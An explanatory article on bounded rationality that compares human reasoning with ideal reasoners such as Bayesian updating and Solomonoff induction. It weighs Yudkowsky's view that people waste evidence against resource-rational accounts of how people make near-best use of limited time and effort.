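# Bounded rationality: how limited human minds compare with ideal reasoners

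## What a limited mind and an ideal reasoner are

Bounded rationality is reasoning and choosing with limited time, memory, information and computing power, as every person does. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study these limits by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, an imagined mind that draws every valid conclusion from its evidence without using time or effort. These researchers agree that people fall short of the ideal, but they disagree about how far, why, and whether the ideal is a sensible standard for people.

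### Simon's objection to economic man

The idea of bounded rationality goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticised the "economic man" of traditional economic theory, an imaginary person who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option will bring him the most of what he wants. Simon proposed to replace him with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. According to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the article, Simon first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, in his collection *Models of Man*. There he stated the principle that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve to behave in an objectively rational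 way.

To choose as economic man does, a person must know beforehand exactly what the possible outcomes are, assign each a definite payoff, and be able to rank any two. If he chooses by average payoff, he also needs the probability of every outcome under every action. In 1955, Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do or could perform these computations in choices of any complexity. His claim was more a challenge to economists than a finding, since he ran no experiment to show it, and he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind.

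In a chess example, Simon took two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. He then searched as he thought players do, by picking a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checking whether the opponent could spoil it, and trying another move if so. He had to examine fewer than 100 continuations. Simon noted that whether this shortcut saves much computation depends on the game. The search may stay manageable if players can recognise a good share of the positions that really are won.

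Simon also suggested that part of what economists call the environment may lie inside the skin of the organism. An animal's computing capacity limits what it can do, just as its top speed does. One can then ask which behaviour is best for a creature with those limits, rather than which would be best without them.

### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Economic man both believes and chooses. The ideal reasoner is mostly a standard for the believing half, and theorists usually model it by Bayesian updating. The reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence in question (the prior) and revises it by Bayes' rule afterwards. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give this rule the place in learning from experience that the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" has in deductive logic. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and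 a piece of evidence E, the rule is easiest to use in its odds form:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and lets us measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another.

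Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. A head has probability 0.8 if the coin is biased and 0.5 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds of bias by 1.6, which is log2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits in favour of bias. A tail has probability 0.2 if the coin is biased and 0.5 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4, which is 1.32 bits against bias. Bits from separate tosses add up. Eight heads and two tails give about 2.8 bits in favour of bias, which takes a reasoner from even odds to nearly 7 to 1, or a probability of 87%.

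We can use the same arithmetic to measure how much evidence a person wastes. Suppose she starts at even odds, watches those ten tosses and ends at 3 to 1. Her odds have moved by log2(3) = 1.6 bits, so she has used about 57% of the evidence in the tosses. Someone who wastes evidence needs more observations to reach the same odds. If the coin is biased, each toss yields 0.28 bits on average, so an ideal reasoner needs about 24 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1, and someone who uses half of the evidence needs about 48. This measure assumes that the person accepts the set-up. If she suspects that the coin has some third bias, or that somebody is misreporting the tosses, she is right to move less, and we would mistake her caution for waste if we considered only two hypotheses.

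### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability also require an ideal reasoner to give probability 1 to anything that follows from what it is certain of, however long the proof. The ideal reasoner is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh (2007) points out the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, knows all its theorems.

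The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the Bayesian theory, raised this difficulty against it in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. To comply with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could take the effort of thinking into account. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it. The statistician I. J. Good later suggested that the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals too little to identify it, and use probabilities to describe what the accomplice knows. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it replaces the reasoner's original doubt about arithmetic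 with doubt about a guessing game.

### Solomonoff induction

Bayes' rule specifies how odds change but not where they start, a gap known as the problem of the priors. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a general solution in 1964. Solomonoff induction weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates them all at once. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints the observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s, then prints a prediction of what comes next. A program that is k binary digits long gets the weight 2^(−k).

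Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weighting from treating all programs alike, rather than from a bare preference for simplicity. Suppose that some program of at most ℓ digits generates the world, and give each of the 2^ℓ strings of that length the same probability, 2^(−ℓ). A program of k digits can be padded to ℓ digits in 2^(ℓ−k) ways without changing what it prints. Together these copies have the probability 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^(−k), which does not depend on the arbitrary limit ℓ. Shorter programs are more probable because they can be padded in more ways.

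*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of predicting what follows ten zeros in a row. A two-line program prints zeros for ever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever needs a counter and takes six lines. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has more weight, so the prediction leans towards another zero. Each extra digit of program length lowers a hypothesis's starting weight by one bit, the unit used in the coin example. A hypothesis whose program is ten digits longer than its rival's therefore starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 and needs ten bits of evidence to reach even odds.

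The method's main attraction is a theorem that Solomonoff proved 14 years later. It compares his predictor with an informed one that already knows the true probabilities. The squared differences between their predictions have a finite expected sum, even over an endless sequence. The limit on this sum depends on the complexity of the true process, K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In Rathmanner and Hutter's version the limit is K × ln 2, so for a process with a 1,000-bit program the total stays below about 693 over infinitely many predictions, and the errors must shrink towards zero. This happens because the true process is itself among the hypotheses, with weight 2^(−K), so the predictor always gives the actual observations at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the truth gives them. A predictor that starts out ignorant therefore falls at most K bits behind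 the informed one, however long the sequence runs. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. The theorem assumes that the true process is computable, and it doesn't take computing time into account.

No computer can carry out the method. Calculating the exact weight of a prediction requires adding up all the programs that print the observations. Some programs keep running without printing anything further, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish. A computer can run more programs for longer, and its total will rise towards the right answer, but it cannot calculate how close the total is. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes K, which has the same problem, as "limit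 computable".

A second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter hypothesis. Defenders reply that predictors built on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. To the complaint that Solomonoff induction is not computable, they reply that a computer can run approximations of it. Neth shows that these two replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always come to agree. Defenders therefore do not yet have a standard that is both usable and universal in the long run. This seems to seriously weaken Solomonoff induction as advice, but it does less damage to its use as a measure of how much a reasoner with unlimited computation could learn from given data.

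### What humbler ideals cost

Even a less ambitious ideal becomes unattainable as the number of propositions grows. A reasoner who considers only n yes-or-no propositions may want a probability for every combination of true and false. There are 2^n combinations, and since their probabilities sum to 1, she must store 2^n − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for ten propositions, more than a billion for thirty, and a 91-digit count for three hundred.

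Dropping probability and requiring only consistent beliefs does not make the ideal much easier to meet. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that tests a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which goes through every combination of true and false. The computer checks one line of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or roughly 3 × 10^23 lines per second, and runs for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe. It would get through fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines, but the table for 138 independent propositions has 2^138 lines, about 3.5 × 10^41. With today's figure of 13.8 billion years, 137 propositions would already be too many. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind holds three million items, including words, facts, memories and skills.

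The example shows that checking 138 beliefs by brute force is hopeless, but it doesn't prove that nobody could check them another way. The truth table is the most laborious method, and modern software solves many far larger problems by exploiting their structure. Still, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Logic with "all" and "some" is harder still. Cherniak points to Church's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every argument in such logic, whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

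Bayesian networks were an attempt to make probabilities manageable. A network records which propositions depend directly on which others, and stores a small table of probabilities for each proposition. If none of thirty propositions depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough, instead of a billion. This solves the storage problem, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing an exact probability from such a network is, in general, NP-hard.

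Computer scientists call a problem tractable, or in the class P, if some method solves it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, whether or not it can be found quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this a conjecture. Cooper's result also concerns the general case. Networks with simple enough shapes remain easy, and a mind that mostly meets those may get by well.

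### Efficient with what?

The networks economise on memory and can still demand enormous computation. This is a general pattern, and "efficient" on its own is therefore ambiguous. At least five resources are in play:

- **Data**: how many observations a learner uses. Sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance.
- **Computation**: how many elementary steps the reasoning takes. For computers the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. Training compute goes into learning, and running compute into using what one has learned.
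- **Memory**: how much the reasoner must store.
- **Energy**: how much fuel or electricity the reasoning consumes.
- **Time**: how long it takes before an answer arrives. Many slow parts working side by side can finish sooner than one fast part that performs the same number of steps.

A mind can use little of one of these resources and a lot of another. Solomonoff induction needs about as little data as a general method can, but no finite amount of computation is enough for it. Simon's chess player avoids nearly all of the computation and accepts some risk of missing the best move. A memorised multiplication table uses storage to reduce the number of steps. When somebody claims that the brain is efficient, or that people are poor reasoners, it helps to ask which resource they mean, since evidence about one may be no evidence about the others.

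### Where the views part

Some researchers hold that people don't use most of the evidence they have. Others reply that people reason nearly as well as their abilities allow, given the time and effort that thinking takes. This position is known as resource rationality. Still others reject the ideal reasoner as a standard and judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the environments where people use it.

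Part of this disagreement is about what a theory of reasoning is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates describing how people reason, recommending how they should reason given their abilities, and setting the standard for judging the result. In its arithmetic example, Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but nobody would recommend them to a child who is bad at addition. Similarly, one can accept Bayes' rule as the standard for beliefs and still think it poor advice for a person with ten seconds to decide.

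The rest of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence and mathematics can address:

- When researchers know how many bits an observation carries, how many of them do people extract, and does the shortfall persist outside the laboratory?
- Why should a mind with little computation need more data, when both kinds of mind may look at the same observations?
- How far can more thinking make up for fewer observations, and where must it stop because the data do not contain the answer?
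- Does the human brain come close to the best reasoning that its computation and energy allow, or could a better-designed mind reason better with less?

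## The view that people leave most of their evidence unused

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, holds that people, even the best scientists, learn only a tiny part of what they could from their evidence. He argued this in a series of essays in 2007 and 2008, including a piece of science fiction.

### A message from the stars

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as a string of binary digits. The changes stop after a month and a half, when the string is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits long, or half a megabyte.

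The digits come in groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are alike. The first two groups differ in only 7 places. After 512 groups the message roughly starts again, which suggests a grid 512 columns wide, like a picture. After years of work, the scientists have two main theories. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To check that they aren't just fitting theories to data they already know, the scientists sometimes show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message, then test the students' theories on the other 224.

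Ten years later a second grid arrives. The scientists can see within its first 128 digits that it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and none of the leading automaton theories. Physicists then work out equations of motion. The third grid arrives after another ten years, and from it they learn about acceleration and have to make a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

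The story is a parable about artificial intelligence, with humans in the role of the AI. The aliens who sent the message are slow and not very bright, and the humans eventually outwit them. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was nowhere near "making efficient use of sensory data", and that the geniuses in the story don't come close to the theoretical limit either.

### How much one more bit can tell

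Yudkowsky is answering people who say that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. He agrees, and says the limit is that we cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that each hypothesis definitely predicts whether the next digit will be 1 or 0, and that the hypotheses predicting 1 have a share p of the probability. A 1 appears with probability p and eliminates a share 1 − p. A 0 appears with probability 1 − p and eliminates a share p. On average, the digit eliminates

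p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals one half. If p is 0.9, the average is only 18%. A single digit can do better than half by luck, since a 0 would then eliminate 90% of the probability, but that happens only one time in ten.

A reasoner who eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each digit needs 30 digits to narrow a billion equally probable hypotheses to one. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter needs about 72. Wasting evidence this way delays the answer but doesn't prevent it, as long as new data keep arriving.

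Yudkowsky names two further restrictions. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a digit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Removing redundancy doesn't shorten the alien message much. If every group were as similar to its neighbour as the first two are, a grid would still need up to about 3.2 million digits after compression.

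Under Solomonoff induction, a theory whose program is 10,000 digits long needs roughly 10,000 bits of evidence, and one grid could hold about 300 times as much. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that a quantity has a limit, they assume the limit must be near the amounts they are used to. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he repeats the half-the-probability limit and concludes that something much smarter than a human could learn from much less evidence.

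The limit is only the most information a digit could provide, though. Most of the digits in a picture may describe the particular objects in view, and those digits are of no use to a physicist looking for the laws of motion.

### Why he thinks scientists fall short

In *Faster Than Science* (2008), Yudkowsky calls academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence". Scientists sometimes change their minds for bad reasons, such as what their colleagues think, and each such change takes extra evidence to undo. He also thinks some debates continue for decades after the evidence has settled them, because one side holds the powerful posts and keeps asking for more evidence.

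He also criticizes the ideal of scientific method itself. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* (2008), he argues that under this ideal, scientists must test their hypotheses and accept a clear result, but can believe what they like until then. Probability theory doesn't allow this. Suppose that 1% of women who go for routine screening have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, from 1:99 to 8:99, which is a probability of 7.5%. A doctor who ignores the result because it isn't definite discards three bits of evidence.

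Yudkowsky doesn't measure how much evidence scientists waste, and one of his main examples is weak. He thinks physicists have been far too slow to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens. A reader of *Faster Than Science* replied that the interpretation became attractive only after physicists developed the theory of decoherence, which first made it plausible that many worlds could look like one to the people in them. If so, we can't blame the delay on neglected evidence, because the physicists were missing an argument.

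### Most of the evidence goes into finding the theory

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, Einstein's new theory of gravity. According to a famous story, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations didn't match his theory. He answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky defends this answer in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), even though it sounds arrogant.

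Suppose that exactly one of 100 million equally probable theories is right. A test that a wrong theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides about 20 bits of evidence, yet about 100 wrong theories will pass it along with the right one. To make the right theory more probable than all the others together takes about 27 bits, because 2^27 is the first power of two above 100 million. After that, confidence rises quickly:

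| Bits of evidence for the right theory | Its probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 23.4 | 10% |
| 26.6 | 50% |
| 29.7 | 90% |
| 33.2 | 99% |

It takes more than 23 bits of evidence to raise the theory's probability to 10%, where a scientist might begin to take it seriously, and only about 6 more to raise it from there to 90%. Yudkowsky infers that when Einstein first wrote down the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out from a vast number of alternatives. This holds even if the idea was a hunch, because unconscious thinking needs evidence as much as conscious thinking does.

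Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein was much more likely to have had plenty of evidence to spare than just enough to find the theory. Having just enough would be a strange coincidence, as if a theory took 29.3 bits to find and a physicist happened to have 29.5. A surplus is especially likely because human brains waste evidence and need more of it than an ideal reasoner would to find the same theory.

### Waiting for the experiment

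Scientists often refuse to treat a theory as confirmed until it has correctly predicted something new. If Yudkowsky is right, this rule applies only to the last and smallest part of the work. By the time of the experiment, the scientist who proposed the theory may already have good reason to be confident in it, and other scientists who insist on waiting are ignoring existing evidence. The scientific method also gives no guidance on which hypothesis to test, although making that choice takes most of the evidence. Yudkowsky jokes that getting hypotheses from a robot-controlled Ouija board would be consistent with the ideal of science, as long as they kept passing their tests. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky says that Einstein simply made better use of data he already had.

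Bayes' rule also gives evidence the same weight whether or not it was predicted in advance. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias Is the Mother of Science* points out that, as a matter of pure logic, the eclipse measurements would have been equally strong evidence if Einstein had waited for them and then shown that they fitted his theory. Predictions made in advance are still preferable because people who know the data can adjust a theory to fit them. The scientists in *That Alien Message* guard against this by testing their students on rows the students haven't seen.

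Yudkowsky admits that his alternative is harder to use than ordinary science. In ordinary science a later experiment will correct a mistake, though perhaps only after a few decades. Someone who reasons ahead of the experiments has no such protection, and one error in a hundred steps can lead to any conclusion. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of completing a hundred without an error is only 37%. He therefore advises people to gather all the evidence they can in everyday life, and to rely on pure thought only when experiments are too costly or dangerous.

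This seems to me to be a larger concession than he makes it sound.

An ideal reasoner can be as confident as its evidence allows because it never makes mistakes in reasoning. Counting the bits of evidence Einstein had does not account for the chance that he misread them. The eclipse observations tested his reasoning as well as providing new data.

### Luck and large numbers of guessers

The 27-bit argument also assumes that people find the right theory through evidence. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance* that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have reached his theory the same way they reached theirs and been lucky.

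Suppose a hundred theorists each have 20 bits of evidence, enough to narrow 100 million theories down to about a hundred. If each theorist picks one of these at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one picks the right theory. However, the evidence of a theorist who does so justifies only about 1% confidence in it. Each doubling of the number of guessers makes up for roughly one missing bit of evidence.

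Yudkowsky accepts that history mostly remembers the people who made a discovery first. He replies that there are too many possible theories for pure chance to find the right one, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. This is a good answer to the claim that Einstein was merely lucky, since it would take more than 100 million guessers to make up for 27 missing bits of evidence. It is a weaker defence of Einstein's certainty. Raising a theory's probability from 10% to 90% takes 6.3 bits, and a hundred guessers can make up for 6.6. So even if Einstein found general relativity mostly through evidence, a modest amount of luck could make up the difference between evidence that justifies near certainty and evidence that leaves serious doubts.

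### Could anyone build a better mind?

Yudkowsky measures people against Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. People fall far short of it, but that doesn't show that any mind we could build would do much better. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo (2020) objects that such an ideal reasoner simulates every possible universe. He argues that this isn't thinking in any ordinary sense, so we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from it.

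According to *vae's Shortform*, Yudkowsky compares the ideal reasoner to Carnot's engine, an imaginary engine that turns heat into work as efficiently as physics allows. Carnot's engine reaches full efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power, and an engine that moves a car must be less efficient. A mind that has to reach an answer within a lifetime must likewise fall short of Solomonoff induction, and Yudkowsky doesn't calculate by how much.

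He doesn't claim that anyone will reach the ideal. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. His view requires only that some possible mind could do far better than Einstein. *That Alien Message* replies to the objection by describing a civilisation of finite human brains that computes nothing uncomputable. Anyone who agrees that this civilisation could work out the aliens' physics must also agree that a buildable system could get far more from a few pictures than a person ordinarily does.

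The story isn't evidence that this would happen, since Yudkowsky decides which theory turns out to be right. But he points out that real physicists have tested whole theories using small differences in particle mass, and that cryptographers have cracked shorter messages. When a reader suggested testing the idea on a limited version of Solomonoff induction, he replied that any AI able to pass the test would be too dangerous to experiment on.

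Other readers objected that the civilisation has much more to go on than the message. Its scientists grew up in a world with physical laws, and they have centuries of observations to suggest what a law might look like. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians would have invented the necessary tools anyway, including calculus and the geometry of projections. This explains how the scientists could describe the right theory, but not how they would know which of the many possible theories were worth trying. Some of the evidence for that surely came from their own world, so they used more data than the few million digits in each grid.

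The reply also requires an enormous amount of thought. If the story's Earth has six billion people, six million of them have Einstein's potential. Ten years of their work on one grid comes to 60 million years of thought, or about 14 years for every binary digit. The humans have time for this because they live through half a billion years while the aliens live through three days, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. A real person has to deal with far more data in far less time, so even if she reasoned perfectly, she could give each digit only a tiny fraction of that attention.

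## The view that people make near-best use of limited means

A person who has only a moment for each observation may do best to learn only part of what she could from it and move on. Some psychologists and computer scientists think people do roughly this. By their standard, resource rationality, a shopper who spends an hour working out which of two bags of rice is a few pence cheaper has reasoned badly, even if she gets the answer right.

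### The best program for a given machine

The idea comes largely from artificial intelligence. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian complained that their field was aiming at something no machine could achieve. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. But working out which action that is takes time. A chess program designed to find the ideal move may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock.

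They proposed a standard called bounded optimality. Take a machine M and a range of situations E that it will face. Among all the programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected score:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs. Only a small share of these play legal chess, but some program must do at least as well as all the others against a given set of grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program that is, but it exists, so this standard can be met, unlike the standard of perfect rationality.

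When time is limited, a less accurate program can be the best one. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives, which could be at any moment in the next ten seconds with equal probability. A careful procedure takes seven seconds and scores 0.7 if it finishes. A quick one takes five seconds and scores 0.5 if it finishes. The careful procedure finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it scores 0.21 on average, while the quick one finishes for half of them and scores 0.25. If the machine always had ten seconds, the careful procedure would be better.

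### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to people, with the brain as the machine and mental strategies as its programs. The best strategy for a single decision or judgement is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost of computing] }, over all strategies h that the brain can carry out.

Here u(result) is how good the outcome is for the person. The cost is what she gives up by thinking, since she can't spend the same time and attention on her next decision.

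Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose any of seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the remaining five. Simon called this satisficing, or choosing the first option that is good enough. She may miss a better gamble, but she is right to stop if looking at the rest would take more time and effort than the likely gain is worth.

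A resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which basic operations the mind can use, what each costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the strategy that gives the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare what this strategy predicts with what people do.
5. If the two differ, revise the assumptions and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

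Lieder and Griffiths describe a study of how people choose between bets. A bet's payoff depended on which ball came out of an urn, and people knew the probability of each kind of ball. Each payoff stayed hidden until people clicked on it. The researchers had a computer search for the best strategies, given that looking and thinking take effort. When the stakes were low and one kind of ball was much more probable than the others, the computer found a strategy that psychologists hadn't described before. Someone using it checks only what each bet pays for the most probable ball and takes the first bet that pays enough.

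This strategy ignores most of the information on the screen, so a psychologist who expected people to weigh every outcome would call it a bias. In a follow-up experiment, people used it specifically on the kinds of problem for which it was the best strategy. This is stronger evidence than explaining a known bias after the fact, because the analysis produced the strategy before anyone had looked for it in people.

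### How many times should you imagine the answer?

Laplace's successors in statistics approximate difficult Bayesian calculations by sampling, which means drawing possible answers at random, each as often as its probability warrants.

A modern Bayesian statistician can have a computer draw thousands of samples. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples a person should draw in her head.

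A driver, for example, might have to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on her way to the airport. She pictures one way the traffic might be today and takes the route that would be faster in that case. Her evidence makes it 80% probable that the bridge is faster. If she worked through all the possibilities, she would always take the bridge and be right 80% of the time.

If she pictures only one possibility, it favours the bridge 80% of the time, and she is then right with probability 0.8. The other 20% of the time she takes the tunnel, and is right with probability 0.2. Altogether she is right

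0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

If she pictures three possibilities and follows the majority, she chooses the bridge with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. She is then right 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 73.8% of the time, which is less than six percentage points better than if she had pictured only one.

Whether they are worth having depends on how long they take. Suppose she makes many such decisions in a row, winning a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. Each sample takes one second, and acting on the decision takes either 4 or 20 seconds:

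| Samples per decision | Right answers | Points per hour, 4-second actions | Points per hour, 20-second actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 68.0% | 259 | 62 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 244 | 74 |
| 5 | 76.5% | 212 | 76 |
| 7 | 78.0% | 183 | 75 |

One sample is best when actions are quick, because extra thinking takes time that a person could use to make more decisions. When actions are slow, thinking adds little to the total time, and five samples are best.

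Real decisions vary in difficulty, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 50% to 100%. They found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it can be best to guess without drawing any samples. Someone with 100 seconds, whose actions and samples each take one second, can make 100 blind guesses and expect 50 right answers. If she draws one sample each time, she can make only 50 decisions, so she would have to get every one right to do as well.

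### Do people think like this?

Vul and colleagues point to experiments in which people look like ideal reasoners as a group but not individually. In one of these, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of a Bayesian reasoner who knew the true distribution of baking times. But individual answers varied widely, and their spread matched the spread of the reasoner's probabilities, as we would expect if each person drew a sample or two from those probabilities and reported the result.

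The match doesn't show how much each person knows. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that these near-optimal predictions are averages over many people, and that each person may be drawing on only a few examples. Someone who remembers the baking times of only two cakes has lost most of the evidence, whereas someone who knows the whole distribution but consults it only briefly could do better by thinking for longer. Vul and colleagues cite other experiments in which people guessed the same quantity more than once and their errors were independent. This suggests that people know more than a single guess shows, at least about some subjects.

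Sampling could also explain a bias called probability matching. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to choose each about as often as it pays, although they would win more by always choosing the better one. A person who draws one sample per choice behaves this way. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people move towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake grows, as the theory predicts. It is less clear why someone who faces the same two options hundreds of times would think afresh each time instead of working out the answer once and remembering it.

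Lieder and Griffiths also discuss anchoring, in which people start from an initial guess and adjust it too little. They report that many cases are consistent with people adjusting until further adjustment isn't worth the time.

In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent. Their individual steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time, so people can apparently depart from it often without losing much. In another task, people judge which way most of a set of moving dots is going, and they earn more the faster they collect points. They watch the dots for too long before deciding.

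These are good scores, but they come from simple laboratory tasks whose rules researchers know completely. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

### Could any behaviour be made to fit?

The table of points per hour also shows how easily a theory of this kind can go wrong. Almost any amount of thinking is best for some ratio of thinking time to acting time, so a researcher who chooses the ratio after seeing the behaviour has not explained it. If someone uses one sample, the researcher can say that her actions must be quick compared with her thoughts, and if she uses five, that they must be slow.

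In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Christopher Bates and colleagues complained that researchers assume a different limit for each subject they study, such as limited time for decisions, limited storage for memory, and limited attention for attention. They would prefer a single limit on how much information the mind can carry, which researchers could apply to every subject.

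Lieder and Griffiths reply that minds do have several kinds of limit, and that how much someone can store is separate from how much computation she can do with it. They agree that researchers should measure the limits separately where they can, for example by testing memory or the speed of simple mental operations. They say that researchers who have to estimate a limit from behaviour should judge the model by how well it predicts something other than that behaviour. They admit that in practice researchers often estimate the limits by fitting the model to the data, and that this can make the models hard to refute.

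Lieder and Griffiths also say that they assume people are resource-rational in order to find good models of thinking, and that success with such models wouldn't prove the assumption true. This is a sensible way to do psychology, but it makes a long list of biases with resource-rational explanations weaker evidence for human rationality than it appears. Researchers might also publish the analyses that work and abandon the rest. Lieder and Griffiths consider this plausible, though they have seen no evidence of it.

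### Who chooses the strategy?

Finding the best strategy itself takes thought. If a person had to compare strategies before each decision, she would also have to decide how long to spend comparing them, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, so they look for the best program, which a designer can choose once for a whole range of situations, rather than the best deliberation for each decision.

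Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution, childhood development and learning play the designer's role in people. People seldom have to solve the theory's equation, because they already have simple rules that worked well in the past and rough rules for choosing between them. They will sometimes decide too hastily and sometimes think for too long. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that everyday mistakes make it implausible that people trade effort against accuracy optimally. Lieder and Griffiths answer that the theory is about average performance over all the situations a mind is adapted to, so a few mistakes can't refute it.

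That answer is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has a list of those situations. It also doesn't show that evolution and learning find the best program. Das, a computer scientist, argues that it will typically be impossible to design a provably bounded-optimal agent, because the design problem is intractable. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits, and they expect people to do worse on new problems and on subjects such as astronomy, where most people's mistakes do them little harm.

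### Beliefs that move the wrong way

A shortage of time or memory can explain why someone learns too little from evidence, but it much less easily explains why she would learn the opposite of what the evidence supports. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised this problem in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths.

Their main example is belief polarisation, in which people who meet evidence against a belief come to hold it more strongly. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news article. It reported the discovery of letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that the Bible was a fraud. Believers who rejected the article didn't change their minds, but those who accepted it came to believe more strongly in Jesus's divinity.

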